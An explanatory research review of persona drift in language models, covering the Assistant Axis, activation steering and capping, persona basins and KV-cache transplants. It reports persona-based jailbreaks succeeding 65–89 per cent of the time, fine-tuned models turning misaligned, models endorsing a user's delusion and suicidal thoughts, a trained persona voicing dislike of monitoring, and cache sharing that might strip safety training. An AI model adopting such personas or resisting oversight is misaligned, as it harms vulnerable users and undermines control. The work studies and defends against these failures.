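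A single number measuring distance from the Assistant is not enough to identify which character has replaced it, because an angel and a demon are about equally far away. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) studied smaller chat models and found that probes recovered more about the persona as they used more directions, up to about ten.

Steering showed that the axis affects behaviour. Models playing a role such as debugger or economist usually still identify themselves as an AI. Qwen, playing a debugger, gave its real name when asked. When the researchers pushed its activations along the axis, away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience. When pushed further, the models often wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

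Steering the models towards the Assistant significantly reduced their harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. It did so more often by redirecting the answer to something harmless than by making the model refuse. The researchers used 1,100 jailbreaks that assigned the model a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, whereas the same requests without a character got harmful answers in at most 4.5 per cent of cases.

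The axis also has an effect in base models. Lu and colleagues had two base models complete self-descriptions from openings such as "My job is to", while steering them with the axis from their post-trained versions. When steered towards the Assistant end, the models more often described therapists or consultants, and less often people with a religious purpose. This agrees with the persona selection model. The Assistant seems to inherit much from helpful human characters, and to become an AI later.

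### Conversations of fifteen turns

To see how models move along the axis in conversation, Lu and colleagues had three other language models play the users. Each simulated user had a backstory and a topic, such as a graduate student who could not stop worrying about an adviser's minor criticisms. Each pairing of model and simulated user had 100 conversations in each of four areas, lasting up to 15 turns. The models under study had no system prompt.

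Coding and writing mostly kept the models near the Assistant persona. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness moved them well away from it. All three models showed this pattern with all three simulated users, but to different degrees. Philosophy moved Llama furthest, and Gemma also drifted during some writing tasks, probably because the users asked for particular creative voices.

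The published curves are averages over many conversations. An average could look smooth even if the model changed suddenly at a different turn in each conversation, so the curves cannot show whether a model drops out of character gradually or suddenly.

Fifteen turns of coding assistance also don't show that coding is safe at any length. *ContextEcho* examined much longer coding-agent sessions and tested 23 models from ten organisations. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The benchmark measures how models behave, not their position on the axis, so the two results are compatible. But they suggest that the subject of a conversation only partly explains drift.

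### What the latest message predicts

A model might drift because each reply starts from where the last one ended, much as successive laser pulses raised the activity in the mouse's hypothalamus. Or each new message might set the model's position regardless of where it was before. Lu and colleagues ran a regression that bears on this. For each model, they converted about 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They then tried to use each message's embedding alone to predict the position of the model's next reply on the axis and how far that position had moved since the previous reply.

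R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, was 0.53 to 0.77 for the position but only 0.10 for the change in position. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits led to positions near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience led to positions far from it.

The leaky integrator, rewritten for separate messages, shows what inertia would do:

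$$p_t = a\,p_{t-1} + m_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's position after message $t$, $m_t$ is the push from that message, and $a$ is the share of the old position that carries over. If $a$ is 0.8 and successive messages are unrelated, the latest message should predict the change in position very well, because it causes most of it. It should predict the position itself badly, because that also reflects all the earlier messages. Lu and colleagues found instead that the latest message predicted the position well and the change badly.

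That is evidence against strong inertia, but users' messages depend on what came before. If a user only ever replied in kind, each message would reflect the model's last position and have no influence of its own. If the model also kept 80 per cent of its old position each turn, with random variation making up the rest, the message would predict the model's next position well only because it reflects the previous one.

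| Assumption | R² for position | R² for change |
|---|---|---|
| No inertia, unrelated messages | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Strong inertia ($a = 0.8$), unrelated messages | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| No inertia, each message similar to the last (correlation 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Strong inertia ($a = 0.8$), messages that only mirror the model | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Measured by Lu and colleagues | 0.53–0.77 | 0.10 |

The first four rows are calculated from the assumptions. The fourth matches the measurements without adjustment, and the third would come close if random variation lowered its first figure. The regression therefore rules out a model that accumulates unrelated pushes, but it can't distinguish a model without inertia from one whose user follows it. An experimenter could distinguish them by sending the same message at the end of conversations that had left the model in different states.

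One of the case studies gives more direct evidence against strong inertia. Qwen received a jailbreak instruction to play a broker of illegal inside information, and its position moved far from the Assistant. The simulated user then asked several ordinary practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the position returned to the normal range. When the user next asked about a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, even though the original jailbreak was still in the context. It had consistently answered earlier requests of this kind.

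Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of an "Assistant attractor". But a system returns to an attractor on its own, and here the user's practical questions may be the only reason the model returned to the Assistant persona.

### Position and harm

Distance from the Assistant matters mainly if it leads to harm. The researchers gave each model one of the 275 roles and an innocuous question, recorded how far its answer was from the Assistant, and then made a harmful request. They used 2,750 different openings and paired each with 440 harmful requests. The further a model was from the Assistant in its first answer, the more often its second answer was harmful, with a correlation of magnitude 0.39 to 0.52.

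Position accounted for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in harm between openings (the squares of those figures). The role also mattered, and models playing demons did more harm than those playing angels. Models that began near the Assistant very rarely gave harmful answers. But the role prompt was still in the context when the harmful request arrived, so the experiment does not show that the first position itself carried over into the second answer.

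Activation capping is a test of whether holding the position steady reduces harm. It changes the activations only when they fall below a chosen level on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

The product $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the current position, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed, so the "cap" is actually a floor. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 10. At a position of 12, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. At 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds $3v$ and raises the position to 10.

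Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of 912,000 sample answers, which was close to the Assistant's own average. Capping a single layer had little effect, so they capped eight adjacent layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. This reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent (roughly 50 per cent in Anthropic's own summary), with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. With a 60 per cent reduction, a model that had complied with 80 per cent of the jailbreaks would still comply with about 32 per cent. The researchers chose the settings partly because they worked well on these jailbreaks, so the reduction may be smaller on new ones.

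Capping also worked in the longer case studies. One simulated user became convinced that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that family members were worried. Without the cap, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the same messages with the cap, Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion. In another conversation, Llama endorsed a user's suicidal thoughts without the cap, but recognised them as a sign of serious distress with it.

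Later work has found limits to capping. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors set from English conversations do not transfer to other languages, because the default Assistant sits at a different place on the axis. *Social Priors* (2026) examined four fine-tuned versions of Qwen whose training had changed how they trusted and cooperated with others. All four had moved away from the Assistant along the axis, but capping did not undo the change in their judgements, so the move does not seem to have caused the change in these models.

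## Whether a persona change is a switch or a slide

A model that has left the Assistant persona may have slid part of the way towards another character or jumped to it. Only a jump would make the new persona a mode. An experimenter can test for discreteness by holding the input fixed, starting the system from many different conditions and seeing where it settles. If it always settles at one of a few separate values, its states are discrete.

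A language model's weights and the whole context together normally determine its state, so the input in this test must be only part of the context. An experimenter can keep the latest message or the number of examples of some behaviour the same and vary the earlier conversation.

### Four patterns that look alike

Suppose a judge scores each reply from 0 (fully the Assistant) to 100 (fully another character), and the average over many conversations rises from 5 to 95. Four processes could produce that rise.

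| Pattern | How it works | Single replies when the average is 50 | When the input goes back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep response curve | Each input gives one level, which changes a lot over a narrow range of inputs | All score about 50 | The level retraces its path |
| Mixture | Each reply is fully one character or the other, and the input sets the odds | Half score near 5 and half near 95 | The odds retrace their path |
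| Bistability | Two levels are stable under the same input | Some conversations stay near 5, others near 95 | The level stays high well past the point where it rose |
| Steady drift | Each message moves the level a little from wherever it was | Scores spread over the middle | The level creeps back, or stays where it is |

Researchers therefore need the scores of individual replies. They can tell a mixture from bistability by continuing each conversation. In a plain mixture, a reply in character does not make the next one more likely to be in character, whereas a bistable system usually stays in its current state. They can tell a steep curve from a drift by repeating the same message, because a steep curve gives the same level each time and a drift moves further.

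Two shortcuts can make a slide look like a switch. A judge with only two labels will make any change look like a jump. A loop between the upward and downward paths shows bistability only if the system had time to settle at each step. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) measured the area of such a loop in an agent's emotional tone. The area was zero for an agent without a stored state, 4.36 when the software smoothed the state over time, and 21.19 with the most inertia. Simple smoothing leaves only one resting point for each input, so the loop it produces comes from lag and would close if the input changed slowly enough.

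### Personas as a matter of odds

The persona selection model treats training examples as evidence about a character. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply the same reasoning to a model whose weights are fixed, and they make it exact enough to predict numbers. They assume that the model weighs two possibilities, the target persona and everything else. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the persona, while steering shifts its prior odds, the odds before any evidence. Both effects add up in the logarithm of the odds:

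$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + am + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model answers as the persona would, $b$ is the prior log-odds, $m$ is the strength of steering and $N$ is the number of examples. The constants $a$ and $\gamma$ set the weight given to steering and to examples.

The exponent slows the growth of evidence. An ideal reasoner would gain the same amount of evidence from every example, but earlier studies found that a language model's predictions improve more and more slowly as its context grows, following a power law. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, four times as many examples provide twice the evidence.

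In the simplest case $\alpha$ is zero and there is no steering. Let the prior odds be 1 to 1,000, a log-odds of −6.9, and let each example add 0.7:

| Examples | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6.9 | −3.4 | +0.1 | +3.6 | +7.1 |
| Probability of the persona | 0.1% | 3% | 52% | 97% | 99.9% |

The first five examples raise the probability by 3 percentage points and the next five by 47, although each example adds the same evidence. The abruptness comes entirely from converting log-odds into probability. Steering that added 3.5 to the log-odds would replace five examples, so the persona would reach a probability of 50 per cent after about five examples instead of ten. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 and the persona still reached 50 per cent at ten examples, the curve would be lopsided, because the probability would be 12 per cent after five examples but would not reach 97 per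 cent until 23.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They showed the model up to 128 examples of a persona's answers, then asked whether it would say things such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want". The five personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist and two kinds of nihilist. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted probabilities correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. The predicted number of examples at which the persona reaches even odds correlated with the observed number at 0.97. Two other small models and Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples, gave similar results.

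The fit is impressively close for a formula with four adjustable numbers, but Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to averages over 100 random sets of examples. The answers could only be yes or no, so the experiment could not reveal a half-formed character. The formula also fails under very strong steering, when yes and no become almost equally likely however many examples the model has seen.

The same curve appears when the model can answer freely. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless facts about Hitler's life, written as questions and answers in the first person without his name. The share of replies in which the model identified itself as Hitler followed the S-shaped curve, with its midpoint near six facts. At the same time, the model's average alignment score on 38 unrelated questions fell from about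 91 to 74 out of 100.

Fine-tuning a model on archaic bird names made it act as if it were in the nineteenth century, but including as many as 90 of them as examples in a prompt had essentially no such effect. Berczi and Kim's team suggest that examples in a prompt can bring out a persona only if the pre-training data contained a coherent character that fits them. They also say that models usually detect the purpose of the examples, and that persona changes produced this way are therefore largely role-play.

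The curve in the formula has no hysteresis, however steep it is. The probability of the persona depends only on the current number of examples and the current steering. If an experimenter deletes five of fifteen examples, that probability drops from 97 per cent to 52 per cent, the same as when there were first ten examples. The formula is easiest to read as a mixture, because it describes the odds of two characters and includes no intermediate one.

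### How a steep curve can become a switch

In those experiments, the researchers wrote the examples. In an ordinary conversation, the model's own earlier replies can act as examples. If this feedback is strong enough, it could turn a steep curve into a true switch.

*Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) proves how strong it has to be when the response follows the same S-shaped function, here written $\sigma$. Let $q$ be the share of replies in character, and let the next share be

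$$q_{t+1} = \sigma(Gq_t - k).$$

If the gain $G$ is 4 or less, each value of $k$ gives one resting point. Above 4, some values of $k$ give two stable resting points, with hysteresis between them. The threshold is 4 because the curve's steepest slope is $G/4$, which must exceed 1 for the curve to equal $q$ at more than one point.

Suppose the model's only evidence about its persona is its last ten replies. Each reply in character adds $w$ to the log-odds of the persona, each reply as the Assistant subtracts $w$, and the prior odds are even. The gain, which is the difference in log-odds between ten replies in character and none, is then $20w$. If $w$ is 0.7, the gain is 14, and the conversation settles with either almost no replies in character or almost all. If $w$ is 0.1, the gain is 2, and about half the replies end up in character. Two stable outcomes exist only when $w$ is above 0.2, so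 the same model might switch in one kind of conversation and slide in another, depending on how much weight it gives to its earlier replies.

Groups of models do show true hysteresis. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of 50 agents, all using the same language model. At each step they told one agent what all the others thought and asked which of two opinions it supported. The agents kept no memory of earlier steps. An agent's chance of choosing the first opinion was a smooth function of the majority:

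$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{1 + \tanh[\beta(m+h)]\right\}$$

In this equation, $m$ runs from −1 to +1 and measures how far opinion leans towards the first option, $\beta$ is the pull of the majority, and $h$ is the model's own bias. The group settles where $m = \tanh[\beta(m+h)]$. The toy switch for roaming and dwelling worms has the same condition for a resting point, with 2 in place of $\beta$.

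De Marzo and colleagues had a group of Gemma 3 27B agents choose between the opinions "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", and added stubborn agents that never changed their answer. As the number of stubborn agents rose and fell, the group's opinion jumped abruptly and traced a hysteresis loop. In one run, 35 stubborn agents tipped the group to a new opinion, which it kept after they were removed. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. No single agent was bistable in either case. The group's memory consisted of its current opinions, which every agent could read. A transcript might serve as memory for a single model in the same way, but this experiment did not test that.

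In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether behaviour carries over from one turn to the next in 20-turn conversations. They labelled whether each answer showed refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination. For each behaviour, they then measured the probability that it continued when present and the probability that it stayed absent when absent. These two probabilities sum to 1 if the previous turn has no influence and to 2 if the label never changes. The sum averaged 1.31 across three open models and was close to 1.6 for refusal.

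If only the latest turn matters, the excess over 1 is the share of the difference that survives each turn. At 0.31, about 3 per cent of the difference is left after three turns, and for refusal about 20 per cent is left. A conversation locked into one of two states would keep far more. Some of the carryover may come from the order of the questions rather than from the model, because Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other, and models tend to treat similar questions alike. When they shuffled the topics, most of the carryover disappeared. But some of it is real, because in a separate check on one Llama model, they held the question fixed and varied the preceding turn, and the earlier behaviour still affected refusal and sycophancy. This carryover can't show that there are two states, though, because the labels allowed only two.

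### Regions in persona space

Beckmann and Butlin make the strongest claim for discrete personas. They propose that persona space, the small set of directions along which characters differ, contains basins of attraction with natural boundaries. A region is a basin if the model tends to converge on it ("privileged") and resists leaving it ("sticky"). To count as a persona, the region must also change behaviour broadly and coherently. Their question is the philosophical one of which parts of a language model could count as a single mind, and they think a persona can be the same individual in two conversations only if it has such boundaries.

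They name three candidates and are most confident about the Assistant, because post-training favours it and, in the conversation they discuss, Qwen left that persona only under pressure from the user. Other work supports the idea that something pulls models back. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues assigned characters to seven models, which reverted towards their default behaviour over dialogues of more than 100 rounds. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far a model diverges from a reference model and found that the gap levels off. Both results are consistent with one basin, but also with the odds formula if the evidence from an assigned character fades while the prior for the Assistant stays the same. If the Assistant has a basin, it can't be very deep, because the therapy-like conversations in *The Assistant Axis* moved models well away from the Assistant.

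The second candidate for a basin is the evil persona of emergent misalignment. As evidence, Beckmann and Butlin note that models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and on dangerous sports advice shifted in highly correlated directions, as if drawn to the same state. They also say, citing Berczi and Kim's team, that a model that turns evil during a conversation is hard to steer back. But the models that were hard to steer back in that work had acquired the persona through fine-tuning, not conversation. Berczi and Kim's team attribute the difficulty to a shift in prior odds, which doesn't require a basin.

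It is also unclear whether there is a single evil region. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) steered models with individual features and found that the three strongest in a Gemma 2 model each produced a distinct form of misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. A model with this damage would behave erratically across many characters, whereas one that had moved into another region should be consistently evil.

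The third candidate, Aura, takes its name from the philosopher David Chalmers, who often gets emails from people convinced they have awakened a conscious being in a chatbot. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study in which a model was fine-tuned on 600 short exchanges where it claimed to be conscious. The training also led it to express a dislike of monitoring and a desire for autonomy. That these attitudes appeared together suggests a coherent character. There is less evidence that Aura is sticky, and most of it comes from one conversation with Qwen.

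That conversation also provides the best argument against Beckmann and Butlin. As the user pressed Qwen about its inner experience, its position on the Assistant Axis moved steadily away from the Assistant, as it would in a slide. The position also fluctuated from token to token within each reply. Beckmann and Butlin take this as a reason to think of Aura as a region instead of a point, but a continuum with some noise would fluctuate too. A basin should also leave a gap, a range of positions that the model crosses quickly and seldom stays in. Researchers could look for one by plotting the positions of single replies from many conversations. For now, the map of persona space comes from one study of three models, as Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge.

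They also need a way to separate personas from roles, or every character a model can play would need its own basin. They argue that roles are shallow, citing Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that playing a historical figure barely changes what a model represents as true. However, Berczi, Kim and colleagues report in *Personascope* that a two-sentence system prompt can produce a persona in GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B at least as deep as fine-tuning does. If so, the line between role and persona depends on the model, and perhaps on how researchers measure depth.

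### What steering many traits reveals

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) examined 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, they extracted a persona vector (a steering direction for that trait) and raised its strength in steps. They called a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly, steerable if the vector brought it out, and intractable if the method failed. Natural and steerable traits formed two clusters, but this grouping of traits does not show that the model itself has two states.

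Zeng and colleagues' experiments with pairs of traits bear more directly on basins. They steered Qwen with two vectors at once, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Both traits remained strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both weakened in 40. If the model could occupy only a few separate characters, both traits should have remained strong less often, although the cases where one dominated do look like competition. Both traits weakened only when both were steerable. If either was natural, at least one survived, so the model's defaults seem to have a stabilising effect. Zeng and colleagues conclude that these traits are better pictured as a map than as a set of sliders. They limit their claims to behaviour, and they did not test random vectors of the same size for comparison, so some of the weakening may come from strong steering of any kind.

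Their attempt to make gpt-oss-20b evil gives rare evidence about individual replies. The model refused to write the examples needed for a vector, so they took one from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral. At its most effective, this vector raised the average evil score to 61.6 out of 100, with a spread of ±44. If ±44 is a standard deviation, it is close to 48.6, the largest possible for that average, so most replies must have scored either very high or very low. The same vector at the same strength therefore seems to have produced a mixture of evil and non-evil replies, with few in between. Some of the low scores were refusals, in which the model noted in its written reasoning that it was heading towards an evil reply and then declined to give one.

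### Comparing the way in with the way out

A mixture can still hide a basin if leaving a persona is harder than entering it. Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, proposes to measure this with an asymmetry coefficient:

$$A = \frac{R_{\text{out}}}{R_{\text{in}}}$$

$R_{\text{in}}$ is the weakest steering that moves the model into a mode, and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the weakest that moves it out. Kelly expects $R_{\text{out}}/R_{\text{in}}$ to be near 1 if the model is only responding to its context. If the mode is a basin, the ratio should exceed 1, and the model should resist weak steering on the way out, then leave the mode suddenly. Kelly has not yet run the test.

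The odds formula can produce both signs of a basin, even though it contains no basin. In the worked case, entering the persona with no examples takes steering worth 6.9 in log-odds. After 30 examples the log-odds are +14.1, so leaving takes steering worth 14.1, about twice as much. The exit also looks like resistance followed by collapse. Steering worth 7 against the persona would leave its probability at 99.9 per cent, while steering worth 14 would lower it to 52 per cent and steering worth 18 to 2 per cent.

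Kelly gives more weight to path dependence, on which the accounts do disagree. To test for it, an experimenter would bring the model to the same log-odds by two routes, such as a few strong examples and many weak ones, add the same closing messages, and measure how much steering it takes to move the model out of the persona. According to the formula, both routes should need the same amount. If one consistently needed more, the model's history would matter beyond its effect on the odds.

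## What keeps a shifted model shifted during a conversation

Two conversations that bring a model to the same odds by different routes can diverge afterwards only if something preserves the difference between the routes. In the mouse hypothalamus, neurons that excite one another can preserve it. A chatbot has the text of the conversation, and a sceptic can argue that it has nothing else:

1. In a transformer, no activity continues from one forward pass to the next. A later pass can use only the keys and values that earlier passes stored.
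2. The weights and the text determine those keys and values, so anyone who has both can rebuild them.
3. If the text and the weights fully determine a condition, that condition is nothing over and above the text.
4. A chatbot therefore has no persistent internal state. It has only persistent text.

Birch defends a version of this argument about minds. He compares a chatbot to a clinic where patients see a different doctor at every visit. Detailed transcripts don't make the doctors one doctor, and he thinks they don't unite the successive runs of a model, which may take place in different data centres. He allows that each run might reconstruct beliefs and desires from the conversation so far, but expects them to differ substantially from those of the run before. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds instead that users talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's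 thread of memory rather than to particular hardware. Beckmann and Butlin disagree with Birch because attention carries forward information that the text doesn't contain, such as a rhyme the model has planned but not yet written.

When the same model continues the conversation, rebuilding the cache from the transcript restores nearly the same activations, so Birch seems wrong to expect substantial differences. Random sampling of the output tokens doesn't change this, because the transcript records which tokens were drawn. For the clinic comparison to match this case, the next doctor would need an identical brain and would have to relive the consultation from the start.

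The sceptic is right that, in ordinary use, a state can persist in a chatbot only if there is text to account for it. But the text affects what the chatbot does only through the activations that a particular model computes from it. A different model that took over after the first words of the rhyming line might plan to end on "habit" instead of "rabbit".

The first premise has exceptions. One is Qwen3.5-4B, which Loos and Eberle (2026) used in *KV-Cache Patching*. In this model, 24 of the 32 attention layers keep a fixed-size memory and update it at every token, as a recurrent network does. The second premise still holds, because the same text would rebuild the same memory.

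The argument fails at its third premise. A recurrent network's hidden state also follows entirely from its starting point, its weights and its inputs, yet it is a standard example of an internal state. If the premise were true, even an artificial network with a perfect line attractor would have no internal state. A transformer differs in that its earlier inputs remain available, so an experimenter can remove the state by deleting them, which is impossible with a mouse whose state was caused by a rival's visit.

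### What the cache adds to the text

The cache contains conclusions as well as a record of what the model has read. Suppose a model reads an order's status in a customer's file, then reads the rest of the file. According to *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026), the model works out what the status implies as it reads, and stores the result with later tokens, especially punctuation and other separators. These conclusions remain if an engineer then replaces only the cached entries for the status itself, so the model still gets the answer wrong unless it reasons step by step first. Appending a correction at the end works much better.

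Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B to find out how a persona carries over from one reply to the next. They used the conversation from *The Assistant Axis* in which the model drifts into Aura, the persona that claims to be conscious.

In the first experiment, they capped the activations only while the model was writing, which kept its replies near the Assistant. While the model processed the user's messages, uncapped, its position on the axis was almost the same as in a fully uncapped run, where the replies had drifted far from the Assistant. During a user's turn, the axis seems to reflect the user instead of the character the model has been playing. The model therefore does not hold the persona continuously, at least not along this direction. Anthropic's emotion vectors are similarly local, whereas activity along the mouse's line attractor stayed high in the pauses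 between bites.

The second experiment looked for what brings the persona back. The model built its cache from a finished Aura conversation. The experimenters then steered the cached keys and values in layers 32 to 47 by about 15 per cent along the Assistant Axis, only at the positions of the model's own past replies, and left the text unchanged. When they asked "who are you?" in ten trials with each cache, the model always called itself a ghost in the machine with the unedited cache and a language model with the edited one. They also asked twelve other questions, on topics such as experience and safety, ten times each. On a scale from 0 for the Assistant to 9 for Aura, the edit lowered the overall score from 5.5 to 2.1.

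The earlier replies had the same wording in both cases, so wording alone does not determine the persona. The model also uses the activations stored with those words. But rebuilding the cache from the transcript would have removed the edit, so the experiment shows how the persona carries over between replies and does not reveal a separate place where it could persist. The edit may also have worked much like ordinary steering, since attention passes an average of the stored values into the current activations. Beckmann and Butlin call both experiments preliminary, and they used only one model and one kind of conversation.

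### Giving one model another's cache

Loos and Eberle separated the cache from the weights more completely. They fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters to show twelve behaviours, then had each original model generate answers using its fine-tuned version's cache, and vice versa. If a behaviour depends on how a model has processed the earlier text, it should transfer with the cache.

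Habits of style mostly transferred through the cache. For example, an original model began to answer in German when it used the cache of a version trained to do so. Emergent misalignment also transferred. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. When the original model used the fine-tuned version's cache for both the prompt and the growing answer, it gave misaligned answers 4.8 per cent of the time. Fine-tuned models mostly lost these behaviours when they used the original model's cache. Skills such as extracting structured records from text generally depended on the weights instead.

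The effect came mainly from a few positions, including parts of the system prompt and the markers that separate the user's message from the answer. For misalignment, including the last token of the prompt made a large difference. Loos and Eberle suggest that the model learns to store the behaviour at these positions because their tokens were the same in every training example. They used a light form of fine-tuning, and models trained more heavily seemed to rely less on the cache.

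A disposition can thus persist in stored activations and affect a model whose own weights would not have produced it. This matters because operators can save computing time by sharing a cache between versions of a model. Such sharing might remove an unwanted disposition, but it might also remove the effects of safety training.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, kept the weights the same and exchanged caches between two personas. Llama-3.1-8B played a terse emergency nurse and answered a question about a dead sourdough starter. At each step, the researchers overwrote its cache with one recorded while the model was playing an anxious coding student. They then counted phrases typical of the student:

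| Layers overwritten (of 32) | Student phrases per 100 words | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | None in a stricter count | Fluent, on topic |
| 9–20 | 15.5 | Varied vocabulary |
| 21–31 | 10.5 | Very repetitive |
| All | 24.8 | Repeated phrases |

The persona seems to depend most on the middle layers, which include the range where steering usually works best. But the transplanted cache also contained the student's own words, and those words alone could have produced the effect. Sun and colleagues therefore ran both personas over the same tokens, changing only the system prompt, and copied the student's cache into the nurse's run. The activations still moved towards the student. Because the tokens were fixed, this control could not test whether the transplant also changes what the model writes. The study covers only one pair of personas, with ten samples of at most 50 tokens per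 condition.

### Removing the cause

In a release test, the experimenter induces a state, removes its cause, and measures how long the effect lasts. In a language model, the result depends on what the experimenter leaves in place.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) applies the test within a single forward pass. The researchers added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place everything the layers between had computed from it. If those layers had already turned the vector into a lasting change, its effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, from about block 22 onward in Qwen and block 18 onward in Llama.

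Pushes might add up from one token to the next, as laser pulses did in the mouse's slow-dimension neurons. Sun and colleagues steered Llama at a single layer, 24 or 28, at every token. With the stronger of their two methods, the activations moved back by 98 to 100 per cent of the push during the next forward pass, in nearly the opposite direction. They call this a restoring response, but we would see the same result if the model did nothing to restore itself, because the vector for each new token starts afresh. They did not test steering at an earlier layer, which could leave more in the cache for later layers to read.

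In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers steered the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model towards a concept while it processed a first exchange whose text was fixed in advance. They then turned the steering off, kept the cached activations, and asked the model whether anyone had injected a thought. The text did not reveal the injection, so the model could detect it only from the cache, and it did so to some extent. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) notes that the cache also retained enough information to distinguish the injected concept from others on a list, but warns that information can persist without the model being able to report it. The steering experiment shows that a trace of the steering can persist after the steering ends, but not that this trace changes what the model pursues.

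If the experimenter also leaves the model's earlier output in the conversation, that visible text could sustain the behaviour. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) found that steering a single neuron in Qwen3-4B switched its output from English to Chinese. Once the model has written some Chinese, that text could keep it writing Chinese even after the steering stops.

### How a reply becomes evidence for its author

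The text of a conversation can keep a model shifted because the model predicts how a passage continues, and a passage usually continues in the voice in which it began. If the last three replies sound like a mystic, the next one is more likely to as well. Each reply the persona produces becomes part of the context, which makes the persona more probable. On the view that a model assigns probabilities to different personas, it uses its own earlier words as evidence about who is speaking.

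This loop makes a model commit to a persona, but it doesn't necessarily push it towards a particular one. Imagine a perfect predictor that gives a 10 per cent chance to a mystic and 90 per cent to the Assistant. The mystic writes an eerie sentence 80 per cent of the time, and the Assistant 20 per cent. The chance that the next sentence is eerie is

$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26.$$

An eerie sentence raises the probability of the mystic to 0.08/0.26, or 31 per cent, and a plain one lowers it to 0.02/0.74, or 2.7 per cent. Averaged over the two outcomes, the probability is still 10 per cent, but after three eerie sentences in a row it reaches 88 per cent. In the long run, about one conversation in ten settles on the mystic and the rest settle on the Assistant, although all start from the same odds.

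A steady drift towards one character in most conversations therefore needs another cause. A user may encourage the character, or the model may infer too much from certain sentences. Both are plausible in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations that moved models away from the Assistant. Simhi and colleagues found that earlier behaviour affects later replies in one Llama model, but the size of that effect over a whole conversation is much less certain.

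Text in a conversation can shift a model even if the model didn't write it. *ContextEcho* measured drift in 23 models using coding sessions that other systems had produced, so a transcript in which an assistant behaves oddly can change a model that has never behaved that way. This is good evidence that text influences a model, but the benchmark did not test the models in sessions of their own, which leaves open whether a model's own replies affect it more than someone else's would.

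### Bringing a model back

If text keeps a persona going, it should also be able to end it. In one case from *The Assistant Axis*, a few practical questions from the user brought Qwen back from its role as a seller of inside information. Berczi, Kim and colleagues measured this kind of return more systematically, but in a model shifted by fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless facts about Hitler's life, then filled the context with examples of an AI answering biographical questions as an AI.

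After two passes through the training data, the model gave Hitler's identity in 71 per cent of its answers, and the examples recovered 68 per cent of the lost alignment score. After five passes, it gave Hitler's identity in 99 per cent of its answers, and the examples recovered 14 per cent of the lost score. In the early versions, the first four to eight examples made the Hitler persona more common. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format resembled the training data and activated the persona before the content of the answers could weaken it.

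For personas induced by context alone, they found that counterexamples slow the change. But those counterexamples were present while the persona was forming, so the result doesn't show how hard an established persona is to reverse. A direct test would add counterexamples only after the model had adopted the persona, and would vary their format. In another version of GPT-4.1, trained to adopt the persona only when a question carried certain tags, counterexamples with the tags reduced the persona from 60 per cent to zero, whereas counterexamples without them raised it to 72 per cent. A correction can therefore fail because the model treats it as belonging to a different situation, even if the persona is easy to reverse.

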